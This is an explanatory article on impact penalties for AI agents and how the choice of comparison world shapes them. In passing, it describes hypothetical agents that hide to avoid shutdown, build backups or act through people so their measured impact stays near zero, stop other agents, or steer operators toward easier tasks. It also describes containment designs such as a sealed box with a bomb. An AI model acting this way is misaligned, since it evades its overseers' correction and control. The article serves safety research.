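# Measuring an AI's impact against a world in which it did nothing or was never turned on

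## What an impact penalty is and why it needs a comparison world

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's score, and it grows with how much the agent has changed the world. Designers use it to get the agent to complete its task while disturbing little else. AI safety researchers have worked on such penalties since the early 2010s, mostly for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

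Any penalty of this kind needs something to measure change against. A kitchen changes between eight in the morning and noon whether or not a robot works in it, so some of the changes since the robot started may have other causes. To find how much the robot changed, we have to compare the actual world with one in which it did nothing or was never switched on. Researchers call the state or world used for comparison the baseline.

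### The side-effects problem

The usual household example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A robot gets reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The reward does not depend on the vase, and going around it takes time, so a robot that maximises reward will probably knock it over. The designer can add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket, damage the walls, or do something else nobody anticipated. Amodei and colleagues doubt that designers can identify and penalise every such disruption. If a reward covers only one aspect of a large environment, it in effect gives the rest no weight, so even a tiny gain on the task can outweigh a major disruption elsewhere.

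*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides the ideal reward into a task part and an environment part. The task part covers what the agent should achieve, and it is relatively easy to write because designers built the agent for that task. The environment part covers how the agent should treat everything else. It is related to the frame problem, the problem of specifying everything an action leaves unchanged, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. An impact penalty is a rough substitute for the environment part. It relies on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to be bad than good. Where that assumption fails, the penalty discourages improvements as well as damage.

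*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) considers AI systems far more powerful than a household robot. Such a system could meet the goal of filtering spam from an account by shutting down the internet, or the goal of curing a person's cancer by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. Designers can add "and don't kill anyone" to the goal, but the list of prohibitions has to grow with the system's power. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed replacing the list with a single general definition of low impact. This is much harder than getting a robot to spare a vase, and a penalty that protects the vase may still fail against a system that can search for loopholes.

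### The formula and its three parts

Most later work uses the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent and its surroundings. At each time step, the world is in some state. For the box robot, the state includes where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Work on impact penalties usually assumes that the agent has a no-op, an action that means doing nothing for one time step.

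Armstrong and Levinstein write the whole objective as

U = u − μR

Here u is the utility function for the task, such as the number of paperclips made. R is the penalty, which grows as the world with the AI becomes less like the world without it, and μ (mu) sets how heavily the penalty counts against the task. They want u to have an upper limit that the AI can easily get close to, and R to have no limit, because otherwise a large enough gain on the task could outweigh any amount of impact. *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012) had used the example of a paperclip maker whose utility rises until it has made a thousand paperclips and then stays flat. A reader commenting on that post explained why the limit helps. Suppose u runs from 0 to 1 and the AI has some option with no penalty. Then no plan with μR above 1 is worth choosing, since even complete success would leave a negative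 total. This argument requires a penalty-free option, and whether one exists depends on the baseline.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a paper from DeepMind, use a form suited to agents that learn step by step:

r(s, a) − β · d(s; s′)

The first term is the task reward for taking action a in state s. In the second, d is the deviation measure, which turns the difference between the actual state s and the baseline state s′ into a number, and β (beta) plays the same role as μ. (Strictly, the penalty compares the two states that follow the action.) The agent receives this total at every time step, so a lasting difference from the baseline can reduce its reward repeatedly. This gives the agent a reason to cancel the effects of its own earlier actions, which is called offsetting.

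Both formulas require the designer to choose a baseline, a deviation measure and a weight. Krakovna and colleagues argued for treating the baseline and the deviation measure separately because they cause different failures. A badly chosen baseline can make an agent try to stop other people from changing things, while a badly chosen deviation measure can give the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. A later review, Naiff and Goel's *Low-impact agency* (2023), also lists the agent's model of the world as a problem, since an agent can only limit the effects it can predict.

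The penalty's weight, β, has to be large enough to deter damage that the task does not require and small enough to allow damage that it does. Krakovna and colleagues compare two agents. One must get quickly from A to B and has a vase on its shortest path, and the other must make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, so a strict rule against irreversible actions would forbid the omelette. A penalty protects the vase and allows the omelette if β times the deviation caused by the broken vase is more than the value of the time saved, and β times the deviation caused by the broken eggs is less than the reward for the omelette.

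Such a value may be hard to find. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that the useful range may be so narrow that one reduction takes the AI from doing nothing to behaving dangerously, and that some settings may have no safe range. The experiments in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which calls the weight λ (lambda), show the upper end of the range. In most of its test environments, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can then no longer pursue any other goal, and the penalty for this, after rescaling, is exactly λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that is adjusted as the agent operates, with formal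 guarantees on how often violations occur.

### Three deviation measures

Two of the three main deviation measures rest on the idea of reachability, meaning how easily the agent can get from one state of the world to another. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

Reach(x; y) = the maximum, over all policies, of E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps a policy takes to get from x to y, E is the expected value, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, a number above 0 and at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a state two steps away has a reachability of about 0.98, and a state the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. If γ is exactly 1, reachability is the highest probability of ever getting from x to y under any policy, however many steps it takes.

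Unreachability measures how hard it would be to get from the actual state s to the baseline state s′:

UR(s; s′) = 1 − Reach(s; s′)

The measure's weakness is that its value cannot exceed 1. It reaches 1 once the agent has done anything that makes the baseline unreachable, so breaking another ninety-nine vases doesn't increase it.

Relative reachability looks at all states instead of only the baseline. For every state x, it takes the amount by which x has become harder to reach than it would be from the baseline, and then averages over the number of states, |S|:

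RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(Reach(s′; x) − Reach(s; x), 0)

Suppose a room has four vases, all whole in the baseline, and for simplicity ignore the agent's position and set γ to 1. There are 16 combinations of whole and broken vases, and the agent can reach all of them from the baseline. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only 8, so relative reachability is 8/16, or 0.5. After it breaks all four, it can reach only one, so relative reachability is 15/16, or about 0.94. Unreachability is 1 in both cases. Oddly, breaking the first vase raises relative reachability more than breaking the other three combined, because the measure counts states without regard to what people value in them. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback.

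Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. Their measure, attainable utility, uses a set of extra reward functions, called auxiliary, and records how far the agent's ability to earn each of them has shifted. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, with n auxiliary reward functions,

AU(s; s′) = (1/n) · Σ |Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s)|

where Vᵣ(s) is the most that an agent starting from s could collect under reward function r. The original version compares taking an action with taking the no-op at the same moment, and divides the result by a scale so that the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter. The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and found that five were enough to discourage side effects in their small test environments. Their explanation is that many goals depend on the same things: a broken vase gets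 in the way of every goal that involves vases, including ones that nobody has written down.

As defined above, relative reachability and attainable utility also treat gains differently. The "max(…, 0)" in relative reachability ignores states that become easier to reach and counts only losses, while the absolute value in attainable utility counts gains as well. A designer can combine either rule with either measure. Turner and colleagues defend penalising gains with the case of an agent that people will shut down if it does nothing. If the agent hides in the factory to avoid this, it keeps abilities that it would have lost in the baseline, which counts as a gain. A penalty on all changes therefore discourages hiding, which a penalty on losses alone would not do. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also hinder an agent from making changes that people want. That drawback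 seems worth accepting for an agent capable of evading its operators.

### Why the starting state is the wrong comparison

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Amodei and colleagues call this approach very naive, because the world changes even without the agent. The hands of a clock turn, and people eat their food. The agent is penalized for these changes no matter who caused them, so it can improve its score by stopping the clock or taking food away from someone about to eat it. Researchers call this interference, and one of their standard tests for it involves a dish of sushi. Another baseline is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing. In that world, too, the clock has moved on and someone has eaten the food. Events the agent did not cause appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out, leaving only the differences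 the agent made. With this baseline, taking the food away creates a difference, so the agent is penalized for it.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned this argument into a definition. A side-effects term gives the agent an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed, some policy scores better than the baseline policy (doing nothing, say). Their own version of the term rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. They proved that it creates no such incentive when it counts only what would also have been achievable under the baseline policy. The proof covers deterministic environments, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result.

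According to Turner and colleagues, using the starting-state baseline assumes that the world already suits people, while using the inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will make it suit them if the agent leaves those processes alone.

Krakovna and colleagues stress in the 2020 paper that the baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, not a safe course of action or a good strategy. It can include harmful events. If a pipe bursts in the flat upstairs while the robot stands idle, the flood is part of the baseline and does not count as the robot's side effect. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise says that researchers in this literature use the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not for judging how well an agent performs.

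Lindner and colleagues go further and hold that the baseline should be a safe policy. They give the example of an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver, where doing nothing from that point on can lead to a crash. The two views are compatible. A bad default can still be used to decide which effects belong to the agent. But the penalty also draws the agent towards the default, because it penalises departures from it, and this is a problem if the default is a crash. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) had already noted in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that where inaction leads to an undesirable outcome, the agent may avoid its task, or complete the task and then restore the bad outcome.

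### A short history

In a 2012 post, Armstrong asked for help with the mathematics of what was then called reduced impact. He followed it with *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), a thought experiment about an AI that builds a paperclip inside a box shortly before a bomb destroys everything in it. His paper with Levinstein is dated 2015 and appeared online in 2017. The comparison world in these works is one in which the AI never began operating.

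In November 2017, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind released a set of gridworlds, toy environments where an agent moves around a board of at most ten by ten cells. In one that tests for side effects, the agent has to push a box out of its way. A performance score that the agent cannot see drops by 5 if the box ends up against a wall and by 10 if it ends up in a corner. From 2018, Krakovna and colleagues, also at DeepMind, used this environment and others like it to compare baselines and deviation measures. They mention Armstrong and Levinstein's world without the AI as one way to define inaction, but in their own experiments they defined it as the agent being present and taking the no-op at every step.

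## Choosing what to remove: the AI, its actions, or every copy of it

To measure what an AI changed, designers imagine the world with something removed, and they can choose what that is. They can remove the AI itself, so that nobody ever turned it on. They can remove only its actions, so that it is on but idle. Or they can remove the AI along with every copy or substitute that would have done the same work.

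The choice of what to remove can change the result completely. Suppose a small firm buys an AI assistant to answer its customers' emails, which used to be the receptionist's job. One day 100 emails arrive, and the assistant answers them all. A simple deviation measure could count the emails that get an answer in one world but not in the other.

- If nobody had activated the assistant, the receptionist would have answered 60 of the emails that day. The assistant's impact is 40.
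- If the assistant had been on but idle, nobody would have answered any of them, because the receptionist now has other work and assumes that the assistant is handling the inbox. The impact is 100.
- Now suppose the firm keeps a second copy of the assistant, which takes over if the first one stops. Without the first copy, the second would have answered all 100 emails, so the first copy's impact is 0. If neither copy had existed, the receptionist would have answered 60, so the impact of the two together is 40.

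### Why an idle AI differs from an absent one

Lindner and colleagues mention the difference between an idle AI and an absent one only in a footnote, where they call it slight and explain that an agent can influence its surroundings just by being there. In the office, the difference is 60 emails, because people have rearranged their work around the AI.

The two baselines can disagree about which option has the least impact. Suppose the assistant can do nothing, answer the 60 emails that the receptionist would have answered, or answer all 100. Against the inaction baseline, these options have impacts of 0, 60 and 100, so doing nothing has the least impact. Against the never-turned-on baseline, the impacts are 60, 0 and 40, so doing nothing has the most. The never-turned-on baseline therefore gives the assistant a reason to keep providing a service that people rely on.

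Other effects of an AI's presence are beyond its control. If a competitor hears about the assistant and buys one too, nothing the assistant does will reverse that. Under the never-turned-on baseline, such an effect adds roughly the same penalty to every plan. This doesn't change which plan is best, but it may leave the AI with no way to avoid a penalty. Under the inaction baseline, the AI can always avoid a penalty by doing nothing.

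Armstrong tried to make the world with the AI more like the world without it by hiding the AI. In *Reduced impact AI*, he points out that if the press records the activation, everyone will know whether it worked. He therefore puts the AI in a private room. After an hour, the AI's mind is overwritten and the room is shaken vigorously. The room's only purpose is to give the AI the option of behaving as if it had never existed. It isn't meant to contain the AI, which he assumes can move around and has enough tools to do whatever it wants. Armstrong and Levinstein use a sealed box for the same purpose, so that any visible impact comes from the AI's decisions and not from its existence.

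Hiding an AI does little good if people are meant to use it. Armstrong notes that an AI could have a massive effect by answering a single question correctly, since people would rush to build more AIs and write philosophical papers about them. Everyone in the office knows about the assistant, so its designers have to decide whether the penalty should cover the ways people have adapted to it.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

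The choice matters most when an AI takes over something that is already in motion, as in Lindner and colleagues' example of an agent that takes the controls of a moving car. At least three worlds could serve as the baseline:

- The AI does nothing from the handover onwards, and the car crashes.
- Nobody activated the AI, so the human driver kept the wheel and probably arrived safely.
- The AI was in charge from the beginning of the day and did nothing, so the car never left the garage.

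Suppose the AI drives its passenger home safely. This outcome is very different from the crash in the baseline, so attainable utility, which counts gains as well as losses, would penalise the AI for it. Relative reachability would not, because it counts only losses, but this baseline makes it too lenient. The car would have been wrecked anyway, so the AI could scrape it along a wall without leaving anything worse off than in the baseline.

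The safe journey has almost no impact compared with the world in which the human kept driving, and the scrape counts in full. If the baseline is instead a world in which the car stayed in the garage, the whole journey counts as an impact, including the passenger's arrival. This second baseline may fairly capture what the trip changed, but it is a poor measure of how well the AI drove after the handover.

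The garage and the crash are both inaction baselines that differ only in when the inaction begins. In a reinforcement learning experiment, it should obviously begin at the start of the episode. An AI that people use continuously for months has no such starting point, so its designers have to pick one.

Lindner and colleagues consider the stepwise inaction baseline especially problematic here, because it restarts the inaction at every time step and the car is moving at almost all of them. They suggest that experts could write a safe policy to replace inaction, but warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. They think researchers must solve this problem before using impact penalties for tasks that need continuous control. If a competent person was in control before the AI, the never-turned-on baseline replaces inaction with whatever that person would have done, which is a reasonable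 substitute. This doesn't work for tasks that only machines have ever performed.

### Whether a death during inaction counts as impact

Adam Shimi and Victoria Krakovna discussed whether a death that occurs while an AI does nothing is part of the AI's impact. Their discussion is in the comments on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), which Krakovna posted under the name Vika. In one of the post's examples, an agent has accelerated a car towards its destination, and a red light and a pedestrian are ahead. If the agent does nothing (the no-op), the car will keep moving.

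Shimi suggested that an impact measure should assign a value to the baseline, so that the agent departs from a bad default and keeps to a good one. Krakovna replied that this is not the baseline's purpose, and that specifying what *should* happen would usually require human input for each environment, which designers of impact measures generally try to avoid. Shimi answered that, intuitively, killing someone by doing nothing is different from not killing someone by doing nothing. Krakovna agreed that impact measures do not account for this distinction. She wrote that if someone dies while the agent is not deployed, the death is neither the agent's responsibility nor part of its impact. She suspected that some of Shimi's intuition came from the word "killing", which already implies responsibility.

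Shimi also proposed comparing each possible next state with the current one, since a death is a bigger change than braking. Alex Turner, who had devised attainable utility, liked this baseline but thought it would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is running now and can avoid shutdown, so letting people switch it off would count as a large change.

Krakovna's answer works for a death that would have happened without the agent. But she also described doing nothing as analogous to never being deployed, and that analogy fails once an agent has taken over somebody's job. Suppose a customer emails the firm to report a smell of gas, the assistant ignores the message, and the customer dies. The receptionist the assistant replaced would have read the email and called for help. The assistant's impact is 0 when measured against the inaction baseline, but the death counts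 in full against the never-turned-on baseline.

Whether the pedestrian's death counts as the agent's impact also depends on the baseline. The car is moving only because the agent accelerated. If the agent had done nothing from the start, the car would have stayed where it was and the pedestrian would have lived, so the death counts under the inaction baseline. It does not count against the agent's later failure to brake under the stepwise inaction baseline, because by then the car will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing.

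### The same choice in definitions of harm

Researchers who define harm face a similar choice. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), start from a common philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a default action, which whoever asks about the harm has to specify. In simplified notation, the expected harm of action a compared with default action ā is

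h(a) = E[max(0, U(ā) − U(a))]

Here U(a) is how well off the person is after the agent's action, and U(ā) is how well off they would have been after the default action. The maximum means that only losses count.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover. If the default is no treatment, the expected harm of treatment 1 is 0, since nobody dies who would otherwise have lived. The expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without it.

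Now suppose a patient gets no treatment and dies. In an appendix, *Counterfactual harm* considers two people who could have helped. One is a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1. The doctor's natural default is to give that treatment, so withholding it has an expected harm of 0.3, the difference between 80% recovery with treatment and 50% without. The other is a passing bystander with no duty to the patient. The bystander's default is not to treat, so the harm is 0. Both did the same thing with the same result, so the harms differ only because the defaults do. The appendix gives no general method for choosing a default and states that no single one suits every situation.

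Richens and colleagues then subtract the harm, multiplied by a weight, from the person's utility. This has the same form as an impact penalty, with the default action serving as the baseline. In one example, an AI manages $80 that Alice has invested in the stock market, and the default is to leave her investment alone. An agent that maximises her expected return minus a penalty for its variability never chooses a trade that would earn her an extra $10 for certain. If the penalty is heavy enough, the agent shrinks or cancels her investment instead. The variability penalty doesn't separate losses the agent causes from those the market would have caused anyway. A harm penalty counts only the losses the agent causes, and an agent with this penalty never reduces her expected return.

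Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. A person counts as harmed only if she ends up below that level, which helps to separate harming people from failing to benefit them. Someone must still choose the default, and Beckers and colleagues accept that their verdicts depend on it and that reasonable people can disagree about it in cases such as euthanasia. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also relies on a chosen default, defining the harm of an AI's decision relative to a baseline decision.

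The office assistant resembles the doctor more than the bystander, since it has taken on the job of answering emails. Under the never-turned-on baseline, its idleness also counts as an impact, without any statement of its duties, because the receptionist would have done the work. But if the firm had been ignoring its emails before it bought the assistant, an idle assistant would have no impact by this measure, even if the firm had since promised every customer a reply.

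### The backup problem

Now suppose the firm has two assistants, A and B, and asks them to move 100 old files into a new archive. Nobody else would do this job. The assistants split the work evenly, but if either stops, the other does all of it. Each moved file counts as one unit of impact.

If A had done nothing, B would have moved all 100 files and the archive would look the same, so A's impact is 0. B's impact is 0 for the same reason. If neither had run, no files would have moved, so their joint impact is 100. A penalty on each assistant's own impact would therefore restrain neither, even if the job were deleting the files. Armstrong was the first to notice this problem, which affects both baselines because B steps in whether A is idle or was never activated. A related problem arises if people respond to a failed activation by trying again.

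An agent could also create the problem by building its own backup. The two would take the same steps the agent would have taken alone, so the backup might not count as an extra impact. Each would then measure its own impact as 0. A designer could penalise the agent for the way a backup lowers its later measurements. But the agent would then minimise its impact across all its future tasks, which might give it a reason to steer its operators towards lower-impact tasks.

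Philosophers call a similar puzzle preemption. *Counterfactual harm* gives an example in which Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, but Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice hadn't, so Bob is no worse off because of Alice. The paper gets around this by holding Eve's behaviour fixed. Eve didn't rob Bob in the actual world, so the comparison is with a world in which neither of them robs him. Bob keeps his clubs in that world, so Alice's action counts as harmful. In the office, we would remove A while B still moves only its own 50 files. The other 50 would stay where they were, so A's impact is 50. B's is also 50, and the total is correct.

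However, holding others fixed creates a loophole. Suppose A persuades an employee to move all the files. If we remove A but hold the employee's behaviour fixed, the files still move and A's impact is 0. An agent with this penalty could act freely as long as it worked through other people. Richens and colleagues don't always hold others fixed either. In their example of someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture, they include the torturer's response because the shot was meant to prevent the torture. That case has the same causal structure as one in which a thief steals $1 from a man and thereby prevents a second thief from stealing $2. They treat the two cases differently, so causal structure alone doesn't determine which method to use.

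*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) splits the total effect of an agent's action into the part that comes through other agents' behaviour and the part that comes through the environment. For assistant A, a total of 0 could be 50 files moved by A minus the 50 extra files that B would have moved in its place. A designer who sees both numbers at least knows that the total is 0 because two effects cancel out.

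### Measuring several AIs together

Backups are one difficulty, and the other is that AIs can be harmless alone but harmful together. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) gives the example of warehouse robots that carry large shelves through a narrow corridor. One robot causes no trouble, but several at once block the way for people. Suppose two robots are enough to block the corridor, and blocking it counts as 100 units of impact. The table compares four ways of measuring each AI's impact. The joint impact is 100 in both columns.

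| Method | Either AI would do the whole job | Harm needs both AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one AI and let the other respond | 0 each | 100 each |
| Remove one AI and assume the other is off | 100 each | 0 each |
| Remove both and charge each with the total | 100 each | 100 each |
| Remove both and divide the total | 50 each | 50 each |

Removing all copies together measures the full impact in both cases. But penalising each AI for the total also penalises it for what the others do. A can then lower its penalty by stopping B, even when B is doing something useful. Baselines of this kind are supposed to prevent such interference.

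*HANSARD* (2026) proposes a system that uses joint removal to explain harm that groups of AI agents have already caused. The system replays a recorded run without a chosen set of agents, while the others remain free to compensate. It compares how much harm disappears when it removes the whole group with how much disappears when it removes agents one at a time. If someone spreads a harmful act across redundant agents, each agent's own effect falls towards zero, but the gap between the two results grows. The gap therefore reveals the backup problem, although it doesn't show how much of the harm to attribute to each agent.

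The pattern also appears in experiments. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) looks for the messages between agents that lead to harmful behaviour. In most of the agent-produced violations that qualified for the analysis, the messages were redundant, so the behaviour could continue after any single one was removed. The method therefore tests sets of messages and selects the smallest set whose removal interrupts the support for the behaviour. It can't test every set, and the computation it needs grows with the square of the amount of text.

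**Making each AI indifferent to the others.** Armstrong and Levinstein recognised that a series of low-impact AIs might have a large impact together, and they proposed making each one indifferent to whether the others exist. Armstrong explains the technique in *Utility vs Probability*. An AI choosing between two actions weighs the advantage of one over the other in each situation by the probability of that situation:

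expected advantage = P(B on) × advantage if B is on + P(B off) × advantage if B is off

If the designer multiplies A's utility by zero wherever B is on, only the last term remains. A then acts as if B were off, without having to believe anything false. In the archive example, A now compares its plan with a world in which nobody moves the files, and its impact is 100.

The technique requires that A cannot affect whether B is on. If it can, the designer also has to adjust A's utility so that A has no preference either way, and this adjustment depends on A's own probability estimates. Armstrong and Levinstein call indifference a patch for one particular issue. They discuss two AIs that jointly aim a laser at an asteroid, and warn that the behaviour of such AIs becomes undefined if they can move around and notice each other. Two assistants that share an archive would quickly notice each other.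 Indifference also makes the corridor case worse, because each robot plans for a warehouse with no other robots in it, where the corridor never gets blocked, so neither has any reason to wait.

The best-known way to divide a joint impact among several AIs is the Shapley value, from game theory. It adds the AIs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one contributes when it joins. In the archive example, whichever assistant joins first contributes 100 and the other contributes 0, so each gets 50. In the corridor example, whichever robot joins second contributes all 100, so each again gets 50.

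The shares always add up to the total, but they can create bad incentives. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) found that when blame is divided among agents for doing worse as a group than they could have, an agent's Shapley share can rise after it switches to a policy that improves the group's result. The same can happen with impact. Suppose one of the corridor robots changes its behaviour, and the joint impact falls from 100 to 90 while the impact it would have had alone rises from 0 to 100. Its share rises from 50 to 95, so the penalty discourages an improvement. The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation, since 100 agents can form more than 10³⁰ groups.

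Rustagi and Saisubramanian use a method called RECON, which needs less computation. A central monitor calculates the penalty for the robots' joint behaviour. For each robot, it works out how much lower the penalty could have been if it changed only what that robot controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries. The monitor uses these amounts to divide the joint penalty among the robots, and each robot plans again using its share. RECON took between 4 minutes and about three and a half hours to solve simulated problems with 100 robots, depending on the setting.

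Rustagi and Saisubramanian also tried a version of RECON on two real robots whose routes made some side effects unavoidable. Without any penalty, about 40% of the states the robots encountered involved side effects. RECON reduced this to about 10%. A method based on difference rewards, which measure an agent's contribution by removing or replacing that agent alone, reduced it only to 39%. The test is small, but it fits the argument against measuring agents one at a time. It does not cover the backup problem, because it assumes that each robot's movements and task rewards depend only on its own actions, so no robot ever takes over another's work.

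Removing AIs together and dividing their impact both require deciding what belongs in the group. Identical copies are an easy case. But if the firm had not bought this assistant, it might have bought a rival company's, which would have answered the same emails. If we leave the rival product in the baseline, both companies can report that their assistants change nothing. We could remove every possible substitute instead, but that includes the receptionist. Then nobody answers any emails in the baseline, and the assistant's impact is back to 100.

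## Giving "never turned on" a definite meaning with a random switch

Under the never-turned-on baseline, someone has to predict what the world would have been like without the AI. Armstrong's proposals leave this prediction to the AI itself, which is a problem because the AI is running and knows it. The probability of an event A given another event B is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

If an AI is certain that it is on, it assigns probability 0 to never having been turned on. The formula then divides by zero and has no answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the same difficulty for AIs that answer hypothetical questions: if the premise contradicts what the AI has learned, any probability could appear valid. This is dangerous when the AI's penalty depends on the answer.

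The premise is also vague. The office assistant might have stayed off because the firm went bankrupt, because a new law banned it, or because a cable was loose. The receptionist answers 60 emails that day if a cable was loose, but nobody answers any if the firm is bankrupt. In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong calls it "asking for trouble" to have a working AI imagine that nobody turned it on. He proposes giving the AI's failure to turn on a specific cause that really could have occurred.

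### A start signal that can get lost

Armstrong and Levinstein describe the basic version, which works as follows:

1. The designers send the activation signal along a wire that passes through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas. The gas has a tiny chance of blocking the signal.
2. If the signal arrives, the AI turns on. This event is X. If the gas blocks the signal, the AI stays off. This event is ¬X, or "not X".
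3. The AI predicts the future given X, and then predicts it again given ¬X.
4. The penalty grows with the difference between the two predictions.

The third step works only if the AI sets aside everything it has observed since it was turned on. *Reduced impact AI* therefore combines each of X and ¬X with fixed background knowledge from before the activation. Given that knowledge, both events have nonzero probability, so neither prediction requires dividing by zero. Armstrong calls this banning anthropic reasoning, meaning that the AI must be able to consider situations in which it doesn't exist. He expects an AI that can simulate physics to manage this, since a blocked signal is an ordinary physical event with its own consequences.

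The switch also makes the premise precise. In both worlds, the firm bought the assistant and an engineer pressed the button. The worlds differ only in what happened to the signal. The penalty therefore ignores anything people did because the AI was built or announced. For example, if a competitor bought its own assistant after hearing about the purchase, it did so in both worlds.

Another advantage is that designers only need to define an event, which Armstrong considers much easier than giving a general definition of "the AI". But the AI still has to find that event in its own model of the world, and if it attaches X to the wrong event, the penalty measures the wrong thing. *The mathematics of reduced impact* lists finding the event as an unsolved part of the method, though a simpler problem than those raised by other ways of defining the comparison world.

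Armstrong has used random events in this way for several purposes. *Utility indifference* (2010) uses one to make an AI indifferent to whether explosives intended to destroy it go off. It recommends a quantum measurement over a coin toss, partly because the measurement's probability stays fixed. An AI might also work out how a coin will land, and once it had ruled out one outcome, its calculation would again involve dividing by zero. *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015) gives the general method: choose a random event that the AI cannot manipulate, make the thing of interest depend on it, and define the alternative world by the other outcome.

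### How unlikely the failure can be

People who build an AI want to use it, so they will want the signal to get through almost every time. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the comparison still works in that case, because a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely the condition is. Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, whatever happens to the signal. If the signal fails once in 100 starts, the probability of both rain and a failure is 0.003. Dividing by 0.01, the probability of a failure, gives a 0.3 probability of rain given a failure. If the signal fails once in a million starts, both probabilities are 10,000 times smaller and the result is still 0.3.

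This can go wrong if the failure is too unlikely. In a comment on *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs. For example, suppose the gas blocks one signal in a trillion, and there is a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody has secretly cut the wire. If the signal doesn't arrive, sabotage is a thousand times more likely than the gas. The AI's "world without the AI" would be a world with a saboteur, and the penalty would push the AI to make the real world more like that one. If the gas instead blocks one signal in a million, it is a thousand times more likely than sabotage, and the problem mostly disappears.

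Designers could define ¬X more narrowly, as a signal lost in the gas. That rules out the saboteur but leaves other odd explanations, such as the AI being wrong about how gases behave. Christiano added that making the AI confident enough in its model of the world to dismiss these can also cause strange results. He thought it better to condition on reasonably likely events.

### Learning that the signal failed versus making it fail

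Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote that X can be compared with ¬X either by conditioning on each event or by intervening to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* illustrates the difference with a barometer. When the air pressure in a region drops, the mercury in a barometer falls and a storm follows. Someone who sees the mercury fall should condition on that and expect a storm. But someone who intervenes by pushing the mercury down by hand has no reason to expect one, because the barometer doesn't cause the weather.

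The difference matters if something else affects both the signal and the world. Suppose there is a lightning storm on 1% of days, and the signal fails once in 1,000 starts during a storm but only once in a million otherwise. Most failures then happen during storms:

- **If the AI conditions on ¬X,** the probability of a storm is about 91%. Given X, it is about 1%. The AI's activation appears to have prevented a storm.
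- **If the AI supposes that someone blocked the signal by hand,** the probability of a storm is 1%, whether or not the signal arrived.

Only the second comparison correctly measures the AI's effects. Under the first, an AI could reduce its penalty by causing the power cuts that a storm would have caused. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the second may be better for anyone interested in causal consequences, but they use conditioning for simplicity. The two methods give the same answer if whether the signal gets through is independent of everything else that could affect the future. This is another reason to prefer a quantum event to a gas that may respond to the weather.

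The switch defines "the AI was off" but not "the AI was on and chose to do nothing", so the inaction baseline needs a different method. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, objected that Armstrong's recipe amounted to a particular theory of how agents should evaluate their own choices. Armstrong replied that he meant the recipe for events that could have turned out differently, not for the agent's own decisions.

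### The master and the disciple

*Domesticating reduced impact AIs* avoids the false premise in a different way, by placing the random event in the AI's future. The design has two AIs, a master and a disciple, in a box full of tools and machinery. It runs on a timetable:

- **At the start,** the master is on and the disciple is off. The master has no manipulators. All it can do is write source code for the disciple.
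- **After 30 minutes,** a random process produces a 1 or a 0 with equal probability. If it produces a 1, the setup copies the code into the disciple and turns the disciple on, unless the code is empty. If it produces a 0, nothing happens.
- **After an hour,** an antimatter bomb destroys everything in the box.
- **From two hours onwards,** differences in the world count towards the penalty.

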